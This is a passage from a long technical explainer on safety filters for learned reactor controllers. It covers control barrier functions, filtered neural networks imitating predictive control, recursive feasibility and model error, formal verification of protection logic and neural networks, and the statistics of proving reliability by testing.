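A plain limit on power would let a controller climb at full speed to 99.9 per cent, where it may be too late to stop. A control barrier function also limits how fast the plant may approach the limit. For a power limit of 100 per cent, the function is the remaining margin, B = 100 − P, and the filter requires

dB/dt ≥ −α · B, or equivalently dP/dt ≤ α · (100 − P)

With a rate constant α of 0.1 per minute, power may rise by at most 5 points a minute at 50 per cent, 0.5 at 95 per cent and 0.1 at 99 per cent. At 101 per cent, it must fall by at least 0.1 points a minute. A controller that always raises power as fast as the rule allows takes it from 95 to 98.2 per cent in ten minutes and to 99.8 in half an hour, but power never reaches 100.

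The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's. If the policy's command is 2 points a minute at 95 per cent power, the filter reduces it to 0.5. This limit slows the climb from 50 to 99 per cent, which takes 39 minutes at this rate constant. With a constant of 0.5 the climb could take 8 minutes, but power could then still be rising by half a point a minute at 99 per cent, and the rods would have to stop the rise within the remaining margin.

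The inequality also assumes that the filter checks continuously. A controller that acts every 20 minutes and holds its command in between could start at 95 per cent, rise at the permitted 0.5 points a minute, and arrive at 105. For controllers that act at intervals, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition

B(next step) ≥ ρ · B(now)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. With one-minute steps and ρ = 0.9, power at 95 per cent may reach 95.5 at the next step. They also prove that the continuous rule nearly carries over when the steps are short, which in their robot simulations means a hundredth of a second or less.

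A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state it covers has an available command that satisfies the condition. This is hard to show for a reactor because the rods change reactivity rather than directly setting how fast power changes, and falling xenon can push power up when the rods are already at the end of their travel.

In *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, Park used a barrier filter to adjust commands from a partly learned controller for a simulated 160-megawatt small reactor. The barrier was the smallest of the margins to three limits: cladding temperature below 344°C, power changes of at most 5 per cent a minute, and a DNBR above 1.3. The DNBR is the ratio of the heat flow at which a film of steam would blanket the fuel to the actual heat flow. The filter changed fewer than 2 per cent of commands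 in steady operation and about 15 per cent during rapid changes.

Park reports no safety violations, even though the simulated plant differed from the controller's model by 5 to 15 per cent in four properties. But that claim is based only on the DNBR, which never fell below 2.15. Judging by the paper's other figures, the filtered controller almost certainly changed power faster than the rate limit allowed. Demand stepped from 100 to 80 per cent and back. A reactor that obeyed the limit would take four minutes over each step, and that lag alone would produce a root-mean-square error of about 4.6 per cent over the 3,000-second test. The filtered controller's error was 1.54 per cent.

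The largest power error in that test was 40.4 percentage points, against 16.2 under an ordinary PID controller. Park says the filter permitted this overshoot because the DNBR stayed high. The DNBR falls as power rises, and its minimum was lower than under PID, so power probably overshot upwards. If so, it reached at least 120 per cent, because the target was 80 or 100 per cent. In a plant with a high-power trip at about 109 per cent, the protection system would have shut the reactor down. The filter's formula contained no limit on power itself. A filter meant to prevent trips must include every trip setpoint among its constraints.

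### A filter for load-following

*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, an October 2026 study by ENS Paris-Saclay and the French reactor builder Framatome, reports a more thorough test. The controller sets how much boron or plain water to add to a simulated pressurised-water reactor, which the study describes as a job for human operators. The control rods follow a fixed automatic rule based on coolant temperature. The safety constraint requires the axial offset, another measure of the imbalance between the top and bottom of the core, to stay within 5 percentage points of its target at all times.

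A model predictive controller can do this job. It predicts 30 minutes ahead, using the power demand for that period, but a single calculation can take up to a minute. The team trained neural networks to imitate it, using about 80,000 of its decisions. They then ran the networks on the simulated reactor, recorded what the controller would have done in the situations that arose, and trained the networks on those examples too. This second round exposes a network to the results of its own mistakes.

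The filter simulates the network's plan for the next 30 minutes. If the plan stays within the limit at every step, the plant follows it. Otherwise the filter calls the predictive controller.

The team compared four designs. Two fed all the measurements into a single encoder, the part of a network that summarises its inputs. The other two had separate encoders for slow quantities such as xenon and boron, fast ones such as power, and upcoming demand. The team trained each design 20 times from different random starting points. They tested every network on 500 runs of 48 hours, and on 175 runs with a kind of demand absent from training, in which the power target abruptly reversed partway through a change. The table gives the share of runs that stayed within the limit throughout.

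| Network | Familiar demand, alone | Familiar demand, filtered | Unfamiliar demand, alone | Unfamiliar demand, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single encoder | 94.2% | 99.8% | 10.2% | 98.7% |
| Single encoder, larger | 93.6% | 99.8% | 11.8% | 98.7% |
| Separate encoders | 97.4% | 99.9% | 24.8% | 98.6% |
| Separate encoders, decorrelated | 97.0% | 99.9% | 25.6% | 98.5% |

All of these networks need the filter to be used responsibly on unfamiliar demand, and adding it made the worst network about as safe as the best.

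The filter achieved this while rejecting only about 1.6 per cent of the networks' plans on familiar demand and 3.1 per cent on unfamiliar demand. The training data contain about 288 decisions per 48-hour run, or one every ten minutes. If the tests ran at the same pace, the filter rejected four or five plans per run on familiar demand and about nine on unfamiliar demand. The rejection rate is a poor measure of how much the plant depends on the filter, because it only about doubled on unfamiliar demand, while the share of runs that the networks would have failed without the filter rose from between 3 and 6 per cent to between 74 and 90 per cent.

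Rejection rates were also nearly the same for all four designs. The team infers that most rejections come from a few inherently hard situations rather than from the networks' average error.

A simulated 48-hour run took 312 seconds with the predictive controller, 20 seconds with a network alone and about 46 seconds with a filtered network. The filtered networks were 6.8 times faster than the predictive controller, and 4.8 times faster on unfamiliar demand. These times come from a workstation processor, and a plant's embedded computers would be slower. The filter also calls the slow calculation in the hardest situations. A one-minute wait is probably acceptable for boron decisions made ten minutes apart, but it would be too long for a controller that moves rods every second.

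The filter made the networks almost equally safe, but it didn't make them equally good at running the plant. The study measured performance by the squared error between the axial offset and its target. The filtered networks' error was 5 to 9 per cent higher than the predictive controller's on familiar demand and 14 to 26 per cent higher on unfamiliar demand. Among the networks, separate encoders gave the lowest error in both cases.

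The table includes only runs where the predictive controller itself kept the limit, so the percentages leave out the hardest demands. In the separate test on demands the controller could not meet, the filtered networks matched its violations but could hardly improve on them, because they fall back on the same controller.

In that test, the controller could add boron or water but could not override the power demand, which a filter placed higher up can do. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, a reference governor enforces the limits by checking the learned policy's power target before the plant's PID controllers receive it. A standard reference governor moves the target only as far towards the requested value as the constraints allow. If the plant is at 80 per cent power, the policy sets a target of 100 and only three-fifths of the change is safe, the PID controllers receive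 a target of 92. The grid gets less power than requested, but the plant stays within its limits.

### Will there be a safe move next time?

Even on demands that the predictive controller could handle, the filtered networks broke the limit in up to about one run in 500, and in two or three of the 175 unfamiliar runs. A filter that looks 30 minutes ahead can allow a plan that leaves the plant with no safe option afterwards.

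In a constructed example, the axial offset is 2 points from its target, the limit is 5, and xenon is pushing the offset outwards by 0.1 points a minute. Adding boron or water takes 25 minutes to have any effect, and the controller decides every ten minutes. The network proposes no action. The filter checks the next 30 minutes and approves, because the offset will reach 5 points but not exceed the limit. Ten minutes later the offset is 3 points, and the filter rejects the same plan because it predicts 6 points after another 30 minutes. But the earliest possible correction now takes effect at minute 35, when the offset will already be 5.5 points, so no available command can keep it within the limit. The predictive controller would probably have avoided this by acting sooner, since it is designed to keep the offset small and not merely within the limit.

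Recursive feasibility guarantees that if a safe command exists now and the controller uses it, another will exist at the next step, and so on indefinitely.

The filter in the French study adapts a method that does have this guarantee, from *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023). In that method, every approved plan must end in a terminal set, a group of states where a simple, known controller can keep the plant within its limits forever. The filter stores each approved plan. At the next step, it drops the first move, which the plant has already made, and adds one move from the simple controller at the end. If the network's new plan fails the check, the filter uses this stored plan instead. The stored plan is safe because the old plan was safe and the simple controller keeps the plant inside the terminal set.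 If the plant starts with a safe plan, the filter therefore has a safe plan available at every later step.

Hose and colleagues tested a filter that can replace a neural network's plan with a stored one, using a simulated stirred-tank chemical reactor and a simulated drone. The network alone stayed within the limits in 99.9 per cent of runs with the tank and 84.8 per cent with the drone, and the filtered network did so in every run. For the tank, the filter used the stored plan 48.8 per cent of the time, nearly always because the network's plan scored worse on the control objective and hardly ever because it was unsafe. Each check took about a tenth of a millisecond, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a full optimisation.

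The state of the French team's reactor has 22 quantities, compared with two for the tank. Some change in under a second and others over hours. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* reports that computing a terminal set for the reactor was infeasible, so the team used the method without one and lost the guarantee. Xenon makes the problem worse. A reactor's natural terminal state is steady power with steady xenon, but xenon takes about two days to settle after a change of power, and the plans cover only half an hour.

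Many machines have an easier option because they can stop safely. Oh and colleagues tested a filter on a simulated car. The filter approves a move only if the car could still stop safely afterwards, and there were no violations in training. The nearest equivalent for a reactor is a trip. A filter could approve any command after which a trip would still protect the core, but it would then do little to prevent trips, and preventing them is much of the reason for having a filter as well as a protection system.

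### When the model is wrong

Recursive feasibility guarantees safe moves only in the model. The proof by Hose and colleagues assumes that the plant behaves exactly as the model predicts, and they leave model errors to future work. The French team also warns that their filter relies on an accurate simulation. Their filter and simulated reactor appear to use the same equations. If so, the filter's high success rates are no evidence of how it would perform in a real plant that behaves differently.

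The usual remedy is to tighten the limits. If predictions of the axial offset can be wrong by 1 point, the filter enforces a limit of 4 points instead of 5. This restores the guarantee if the designers can show that the error never exceeds 1 point. But tighter limits can reduce output a lot. The power predictions from PUR-1's digital twin, for example, were off by 9.2 per cent on average. If a filter's predictions could be that much too low, it would have to hold predicted power below about 91 per cent to keep true power below 100 per cent. Even that margin would cover only the average error. A filter that starts each prediction from fresh measurements should be more accurate over a few minutes, but someone would have to establish by how much.

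Learned filters can fail completely. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a barrier filter, based on a learned model, that worked in four of six simulated tasks. In the other two, which involved a walking robot and a running robot, it never enforced the speed limit during training. The model fitted these robots so badly that any command satisfied the filter's condition and passed through. An operator who saw no interventions could easily conclude that the policy was behaving well.

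A badly matched safety filter can be worse than none. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a robot policy without a filter completed 57.8 per cent of its runs safely on one task. Adding a learned filter that was trained in advance and then left unchanged lowered the share to 18.2 per cent, while a version that kept adapting during operation raised it to 80.2 per cent. Such adaptation is a problem for a reactor, because a filter that changes while the plant runs is no longer the one that engineers tested.

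*FAITH* (2026), another method with a learned filter, states that its theoretical result applies to a perfect filter and is not a guarantee for the controller in use. A filter with a fixed physical model gives engineers more to examine, because they can compare its predictions with plant records for each kind of manoeuvre and see where the errors grow.

### Training with the filter

The French networks were trained without their filter, which was added afterwards. This approach is simple but often makes a controller perform worse, according to Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) in *Safety Filtering While Training*. In their experiments with a small drone, in simulation and in real flight, policies performed better when they trained with the filter in place and learned to allow for it.

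*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a problem that can arise when a safety filter overrides a policy's commands. When a humanoid robot's policy commands a reach into a forbidden area, the filter holds the hand outside. The hand is now off target, so the policy commands the reach again, and the robot jerks back and forth. Similarly, a reactor policy could repeatedly command rod withdrawals that the filter blocks, which could wear out the rod drives without ever breaking a limit.

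A filter can also push a system into conditions that were absent from the policy's training. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier filter often moved a robot arm into positions that its policy had trouble recovering from. A different filter, which only slowed the arm along its planned path, had a 51 per cent higher success rate in simulation. This suggests that a reactor filter should slow a power change where it can, rather than substitute a combination of rods and boron that the policy has never seen. The French team probably had less trouble with both problems, because their fallback was the controller that the networks were trained to imitate.

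A policy trained with a safety filter from the start can learn to need fewer corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a policy to steer a drifting car. The filter made large corrections early in training and fewer later, and the policy learned faster than one trained without a filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

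Oh and colleagues proved that a policy that trains and operates behind a perfect filter can, given enough training, earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. A perfect filter blocks every command that would take the system out of the largest possible set of safe states, and blocks nothing else. The result holds even if the policy is given no information about the filter.

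However, the theorem applies only to the commands that come out of the filter. At 95 per cent power with the barrier rule described earlier, a policy might command a rise of 1, 5 or 50 points a minute. The filter uses action projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. It turns all three into 0.5, so they earn the same reward and training does not favour the mildest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A policy trained this way could perform optimally with the filter but issue dangerous commands if the filter failed.

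The common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the controller's score that grows with the size of the filter's correction. The request for 50 points a minute then scores worse than the request for 1. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, one type of learning algorithm did much better with the penalty when balancing a pendulum and a drone, but slightly worse when steering around obstacles to a goal. The best route in the obstacle task runs close to the unsafe area, so avoiding corrections conflicts with taking that route. Designers must also choose the penalty's weight, and with another algorithm, large weights could spoil the pendulum controller.

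Markgraf and colleagues also compared two ways of including the filter in training. Designers can treat the filter as part of the plant, so the policy learns about it only from results. Or they can make it the policy's last layer, so the training algorithm can calculate how each correction depends on the proposed command. For policies that always give the same command in the same state, using the filter as the last layer caused several training runs to fail, because when the filter cancels a change to the proposed command, the algorithm has no signal to learn from. With added penalties, this method matched or beat the other, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

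Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with both a barrier filter and a safety term in the reward, then removed the filter. The robot climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without it. Removing the filter saves computing time, which is limited on a robot. A reactor controller that decides every few minutes has enough time to run the filter, so its designers can train the policy to avoid needing the filter's corrections and keep the filter as well.

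### The protection system behind the filter

A safety filter shares many weaknesses with the controller it checks because it normally uses the same sensors, and often the same computer and plant model. If a power sensor reads 5 per cent low, the controller and the filter will both treat 105 per cent power as 100. A programming error or an optimisation that doesn't finish in time can also leave the filter without a safe command to send.

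The independent protection system that backs up the filter does not depend on it or need a forecast. Rod shadowing can still distort its neutron readings, but an error in the filter's model cannot stop the protection system from dropping the control rods.

The protection system is reliable because it is simple, but its simplicity also means that it responds to a measured value only after the value has passed a setpoint. With a filter limit of 100 per cent and a trip at 109, the plant with the faulty sensor could run at 105 per cent for weeks without either safeguard acting. When the axial offset leaves its band, the operators' deadlines start, but this doesn't in itself trip the reactor, so a filter that keeps the offset in the band does something the protection system doesn't do directly.

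Neither safeguard stops a poor decision that stays within the limits. A controller might add too much boron every evening and dilute it every morning, producing needless waste water. Power, temperature and axial offset would all stay normal, so the filter would pass every command and no channel would trip.

A plant can't make up for a bad controller by tripping more often. Immediately after a trip, the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of its full-power heat, close to 200 megawatts in a large reactor, so pumps and power supplies have to keep working. Rising xenon can then prevent a restart for a day or more. Each trip is also another chance for the protection system to fail. If it failed once in 100,000 demands, a figure invented for this example, a controller that needed it once a year would lead to one failure per 100,000 years of operation, while one that needed it ten times a year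 would lead to one per 10,000 years.

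## Can obedience to the rules be proved before the plant runs?

Before a plant relies on a controller, a filter or a protection system, the plant's owner needs evidence that the equipment follows its rules. A proof covers every case, but only for a mathematical model of the equipment. Statistical testing estimates how often the real program fails, provided the tests resemble the work it will do. Engineers can also simulate emergencies that nobody would stage in a real reactor, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator.

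### Model checking in Finnish plants

Engineers mostly draw reactor protection software as diagrams. Each block does one small job, such as comparing a temperature with a setpoint or recording that an operator pressed a button, and lines carry signals between the blocks. If engineers model the signals as taking a limited set of values, the diagram has a finite number of states, and a program called a model checker can cover every state the diagram can reach. An analyst writes a requirement in temporal logic, and the model checker either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the requirement.

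VTT, Finland's state research centre, has used the method on nuclear projects since 2008. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports 66 confirmed design faults in instrumentation and control (I&C) by 2020. They came from the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the replacement of the controls at Loviisa, and the plans for Hanhikivi 1, which was never built. A third could make equipment act when nothing was wrong. Twenty involved events with very exact timing, down to milliseconds, and in 18 an operator did the wrong thing or acted at the wrong moment. Pakonen's thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), reports that the total has since passed a hundred, counting railway projects. Some of the faults were in designs that had already been rigorously tested.

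In *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, Pakonen gives a simplified version of one design issue, which involved three redundant subsystems. Operators were supposed to be able to disconnect only one at a time for maintenance. In the model checker's counterexample, an operator disconnects the first subsystem, switches the second off-line at the exact moment of releasing the first switch, and then does the same with the third. The logic registers only one active switch at any time, so all three subsystems end up disconnected at once.

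The original diagram had 49 blocks but about 10¹⁵ reachable states. At a million states a second, a test rig would need 31 years to visit them all. A model checker avoids this by representing huge sets of states with compact formulas. One took 5 to 15 seconds on a laptop processor to analyse another of VTT's models, which had 6.6 × 10¹³ states.

These results apply to diagrams of the logic, and the equipment can still fail in other ways. Pakonen says VTT's projects had checked the logic as if it ran "in a vacuum", without the ageing hardware underneath. Later research added single hardware failures to the models with almost no extra computation. The analyst also has to think of the right requirement to check. VTT found one fault, in the logic that selects a control setpoint, while checking a requirement that did not directly concern it.

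The code the computer runs must also match the diagram the engineers drew. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome handles this in the product family used for Olkiluoto 3's protection system. One program translates the diagram into C code. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that every block and connection in the C code matches the diagram, and that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. A compiler called CompCert then produces the machine instructions. Its developers have proved that its optimising steps preserve the program's meaning, and a proof checker rechecks that proof each time somebody builds the compiler.

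Even this compiler contains some unproved code. One such part handled copying blocks of memory, and Berard and Kreckel replaced most of it with proved code. Together with a matching change to the code generator, this made the functions that bring in signals run 1.9 times as fast on average, though Framatome has yet to adopt the improvement. Berard and Kreckel say that none of this will replace testing the complete system.

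A small neural network could go through the same compiler, since it is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. The proof would then guarantee that the plant's computer runs the network that training produced, including any errors it learned.

### HARDENS, a trip system built for proof

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, paid the software company Galois to build a demonstration reactor trip system, HARDENS, in 2021 and 2022 to test how far proof can go. Galois' *HARDENS*, the guide to the project's code, describes how engineers turned the written requirements into logical formulas. Automatic solvers checked that the formulas did not contradict one another and that some program could satisfy them all, whatever inputs arrived. The team then wrote an executable model of the whole system and checked it against the requirements, partly by proof.

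For a few critical components, software generated C code directly from the model, and engineers wrote a second version by hand. Galois proved that both versions match the model and each other, so the trip system can use them as redundant copies. It also proved that a small processor correctly implements its published instruction set. Galois had only sketched the three-core chip that would run the software when it wrote the guide, but its *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* now lists the chip as part of the demonstrator. The project did not cover security engineering.

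Birla, Carte and colleagues (2024), in *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, describe HARDENS as a proof of concept. They work for the NRC, which hopes that such evidence will make approval of digital protection systems quicker and cheaper without lowering the standard. They argue partly that the logic of a protection system is simple. That is a fair description of logic that compares measurements with setpoints and counts votes, but not of a controller that plans around xenon.

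HARDENS also shows the limits of proof. A separate research team arranged its evidence into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use, and found gaps, mostly in the supporting evidence. Birla and colleagues write that the results of STPA, a hazard analysis method, depend strongly on the analyst's competence. If the analyst misses a hazard, the requirements will omit it, and the program can still be proved to meet them.

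### Putting bounds on a neural network

A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands of weights that mean little individually, rather than from blocks with their own requirements, so engineers prove properties of its outputs. A verification tool takes a whole range of readings at once and calculates limits on what the network could command anywhere in that range.

In a constructed example, x is the number of points by which power exceeds its target, and u is the rod command, which is positive for withdrawal. The network has two neurons, a and b:

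a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 2)

u = −a + 2b

Under the rule, the controller must not withdraw rods when power is between 1 and 3 points too high. Over that range, a is between 1 and 3, and b is between 0 and 1. The highest value of u that these limits allow is −1 + 2 = 1, so the tool cannot yet rule out a withdrawal. But a equals 1 only when x is 1, and b equals 1 only when x is 3, so the two can't happen together. The tool can exclude that combination by splitting the range. For x between 1 and 2, b is zero and u is at most −1. For x between 2 and 3, a is at least 2 and b is at most 1, so u is at most 0. The rule therefore holds for every reading from 1 to 3, which testing a finite number of readings could not establish.

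Larger networks need many more splits. Any neuron that might be either on or off within the range can force the tool to consider both cases, so 30 undecided neurons could mean a billion combinations. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool they tested on a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of the system's networks had 300 neurons and five inputs. Some questions took minutes and others more than a day. Later tools answer most of the same questions within a couple of minutes and can prove some properties of image classifiers with millions of weights.

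The image results are less relevant to reactors than their size suggests. They usually concern tiny changes to a single picture, across which most neurons stay on or stay off. A reactor rule has to hold over a wide range of powers, temperatures and xenon levels, so far more neurons could be either on or off. Reactor controllers need few inputs, so a tool can cut the range into small boxes and check each one. This works for three or four inputs, but ten inputs with ten slices each would produce ten billion boxes.

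Many of these tools also assume exact arithmetic, while a plant's computer rounds its numbers. The difference is usually tiny, but it may invalidate a proof that leaves no margin for error.

### Following the network and the plant together

Proving a rule about single commands is not enough, because each command changes the readings that the network receives next. Reachability analysis covers the network and the plant together. It starts with a set of possible plant states, bounds the commands the network could give in those states, and uses a model of the plant to bound the states that could follow. It repeats this for each time step and checks whether any reachable state breaks a limit.

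The bounds can grow until they are useless. Suppose the error in power, x, is at most 1 point in either direction, the network commands a correction of u = −0.5x, and the next error is x + u. The true error halves at every step. But a tool that treats x and u as unrelated allows for an error of 1 with a correction of +0.5, so its bound on the next error is 1.5. After ten steps its bound is 58 points, while the true error is at most a thousandth of a point. Better tools track how u depends on x, but this takes more computation, and their approximation errors still accumulate over a long run.

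A proof has to cover a long period because xenon levels in a reactor keep changing for many hours after a change in power. Covering 48 hours takes 288 steps if the controller acts every ten minutes, and 172,800 if it acts every second. A reactor model also has too many variables for exact calculation. Approximate methods can handle more of them, but their bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

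If engineers can find a set of states that the plant never leaves in one step, they need to check only that step to cover all time. In the example, errors between −1 and 1 shrink to between −0.5 and 0.5, so the error can never leave the original range. Control barrier functions use the same idea, but finding such a set for a reactor is hard.

A proof of this kind applies to the equations that model the plant, not to the plant itself. Engineers can bring the model closer to the plant by adding an unknown disturbance w, so that the next error is 0.5x + w. The error still stays within 1 point as long as w never exceeds 0.5 in either direction. The proof then covers the real plant as long as the plant never differs from the model by more than half a point in one step. Engineers can check this only by measurement, and measurements cover only the conditions in which they were taken.

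### How many tests are enough?

Testing avoids the need for a proof about the network's inner workings. Suppose a controller fails with probability p on each demand, meaning each occasion when it has to act correctly, and that failures are independent. The chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true probability is below p, engineers need a record so clean that a controller as bad as p would achieve it with probability of at most 1 − C:

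(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of failure-free demands:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability per demand below | Demands needed for 95% confidence | Demands needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Even if all 30 of Sun and colleagues' test runs had been clean, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 9.5 per cent of runs break a limit. Five hundred clean runs would lower that figure to 0.6 per cent, or one run in 167. If one demand in the series fails and engineers accept the failure without changing the controller, they need about 66,400 demands instead of 46,050 to make the strictest claim in the table. If they fix the controller, they have to restart the count because the earlier tests were of a different controller.

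Simulation makes this many runs practical. At the French team's speed of 46 seconds for a filtered 48-hour run, one processor could complete 46,050 runs in under a month, while a real reactor would need 252 years.

Two papers from 1993 are still the standard account of the limits of testing. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours, or even once in a billion. A billion hours is 114,000 years, so a thousand copies tested side by side would still need more than a century to accumulate that many. The paper also rejects the obvious workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing this to the required precision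 would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Somebody who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, λ, and then watches it run for a time t without failure should give each possible rate a weight of t · e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another period of the same length is then

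∫ t · e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

A year without failure justifies only a 50% chance of a second year without failure. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar systems, can improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that it could not plausibly improve them by many powers of ten.

A learned controller doesn't have to meet such a standard if an independent protection system backs it up. Its owner might need to show only that it causes less than one trip a year. Three reactor-years without a trip would show this with 95 per cent confidence, and a group of similar plants could accumulate them quickly. The protection system must meet the stricter standard, and its simple logic is much better suited to proof, which is a good reason to keep learning out of it.

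### Tests that resemble use

All these calculations assume that the tests contain the same mix of demands that the plant will meet. In a hypothetical example, a controller fails on one in a hundred abrupt reversals of the power target and never on anything else. Reversals make up one test in a thousand, so the failure rate in testing is 1 in 100,000. The controller has a 63 per cent chance of passing 46,050 tests without a failure, and its owner would then claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the grid operator later starts sending reversals in one run out of ten, the true rate rises to 1 in 1,000, even though the controller has not changed and the arithmetic was correct.

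Learned controllers are especially prone to this, because goal misgeneralisation appears only in conditions that ordinary test runs may never include. The program in the coin experiment would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level. Engineers can oversample rare conditions to find such faults, then weight the results by how often they expect each condition in service. But these weights are also estimates, and engineers can't assign one to a condition they haven't thought of.

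### A framework of repeatable tests

An alternative is to choose a few severe scenarios and require the controller to pass every one. Nuclear engineers have long analysed reactor designs this way. *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control* (Ibrahim and Lim, 2025) applies the method to a learned controller for the valve that admits steam to a plant's turbine. It runs eight fixed ten-minute scenarios in a simulator, including a sudden rise in demand, noisy sensors and a cascade of faults. The tests involve no randomness, so every rerun gives the same result.

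To pass a scenario, the controller must spend no time in unsafe conditions, score at least 0.90 for following demand, keep the turbine's overspeed within 5 per cent, and keep a combined measure of the disturbance's severity below a set limit. One failure disqualifies it. Ibrahim and Lim report that the learned controller passed every scenario, while a PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller, which follows graded rules of thumb, failed in the hardest ones. They had tuned both with an optimisation program, so these were credible baselines.

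Repeatability is useful to a regulator because an inspector can rerun a scenario, get identical numbers and trace each command to a recorded version of the software. The inspector can therefore check whether the developer reported the tests accurately. But the regulator also wants to know what happens in situations the tests didn't cover, and rerunning the same tests adds no information about those. Even if the eight scenarios had been random samples of plant operation, eight passes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 31 per cent of runs fail.

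The test scenarios are deliberately worse than normal operation, but a neural network that handles them may still fail in milder events. In Lee and colleagues' rod-control experiment, the largest model missed its targets only on small power changes. Severe tests can replace mild ones for a pressure vessel, because a vessel that holds at high pressure also holds at low pressure. For them to do so for a controller, somebody must first show that its errors grow with the severity of the event.

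Ibrahim and Lim set the effect of temperature on reactivity to zero to isolate the controller's behaviour. In their published equations, the valve position then has no effect on the reactor's power or on the temperature of its fuel and coolant. One of the safety limits is a fuel temperature of 1,500°C, but no valve command could cause or prevent a breach of it. The tests cover the turbine side of the plant and provide almost no evidence about whether the controller would keep a reactor within its limits.

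The frequency limit is hardly more demanding. The simulated grid runs at 60 hertz, and the listed trip threshold is 49 hertz. North American grid operators typically start disconnecting customers before the frequency falls to 59 hertz. The median lowest frequency was about 58.9 hertz for all three controllers, almost 10 hertz above the threshold.

The controller had also trained on noisy sensors, drifting plant parameters and cascading faults, all of which appear in the final tests. The framework's records include the version of the controller with the best average score across the scenarios. If that was the version tested, its pass is weaker evidence because the scenarios had already helped to select it.

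In a supplementary check at 80 per cent power, the learned controller scored about 0.78 on average, below the framework's threshold of 0.90. Ibrahim and Lim still claim that it passed at both power levels. They exclude the check from their licensing conclusions, but a rule that disqualifies a controller for one failure ought to apply to this check too.

The paper calls its output "licensing-grade proof", though it lists the lack of formal proofs among its limitations and proposes reachability analysis as a remedy. The network has two layers of 512 neurons and few inputs, so current tools could probably prove that its individual commands obey some rules. A proof for the closed loop would be much harder, since each ten-minute scenario contains 12,000 control steps.

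### When the simulator is wrong

Simulated tests carry over to the plant only as far as the simulator agrees with it. A run in the real plant can break a limit in two ways. Either the same run would have broken the limit in the simulator, or the simulator would have shown a safe run and been wrong. Therefore

Pr(plant breaks a limit) ≤ Pr(simulator breaks it) + Pr(simulator is wrongly safe)

A month of computing can push the first term on the right below 1 in 10,000. The second term depends on comparisons with the real plant, which are slow to collect. Suppose operators compare the simulator with the plant over 300 representative manoeuvres and never find a case where the simulator predicts a safe outcome but the plant's outcome is unsafe. At 95 per cent confidence, the second term could still be as high as 1 per cent. The total could then also be about 1 per cent, a hundred times the figure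 from simulation alone, and running another million simulations would barely change it.

Close agreement on average between a digital twin and its reactor is not enough either. Theos and colleagues propose that a twin should be more than 90 per cent accurate. Their twin of PUR-1 meets that standard for power on average, but its mean error is about as large as the usual margin between full power and the high-power trip, so a twin with that much error could not reliably distinguish normal operation from a trip.

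Simulator errors matter most when engineers test a controller on the same simulator they used to train it, because a manoeuvre that depends on a flaw in that simulator will pass. Testing on a second, more detailed simulator can catch this, as it did with Sun and colleagues' policy. But two simulators may share an error, particularly if their developers used the same data from the same plant.

The next stage is usually to connect the actual control computer to the simulator, which exposes delays and timing faults. Ibrahim and Lim plan to do this. This test checks the controller's hardware thoroughly, but the reactor is still simulated.

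### Evidence after retraining

Plants change as fuel burns and equipment wears, so a controller's owner will eventually want to retrain it. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the result is statistically a new program with no track record. The formula for failure-free demands does not account for any expectation, which an engineer may reasonably have, that a lightly retrained network will behave like the old one.

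Conventional software is easier to change than a neural network. If engineers alter one block in a diagram, they can trace which other blocks depend on it and concentrate their checks there. Berard and Kreckel see this as one of the main benefits of a proved toolchain, which can support small changes to the diagrams later in a plant's life. Engineers can't treat a change to a network as local, because each weight may affect the response to almost any reading.

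Some evidence remains valid when engineers replace the network. A proof that a compiler is correct covers any program it compiles, and a proof that a safety filter blocks every unsafe command can cover any controller. Test results for a filter and a network working together don't carry over, because the new network will propose different commands and lead the plant into different states.

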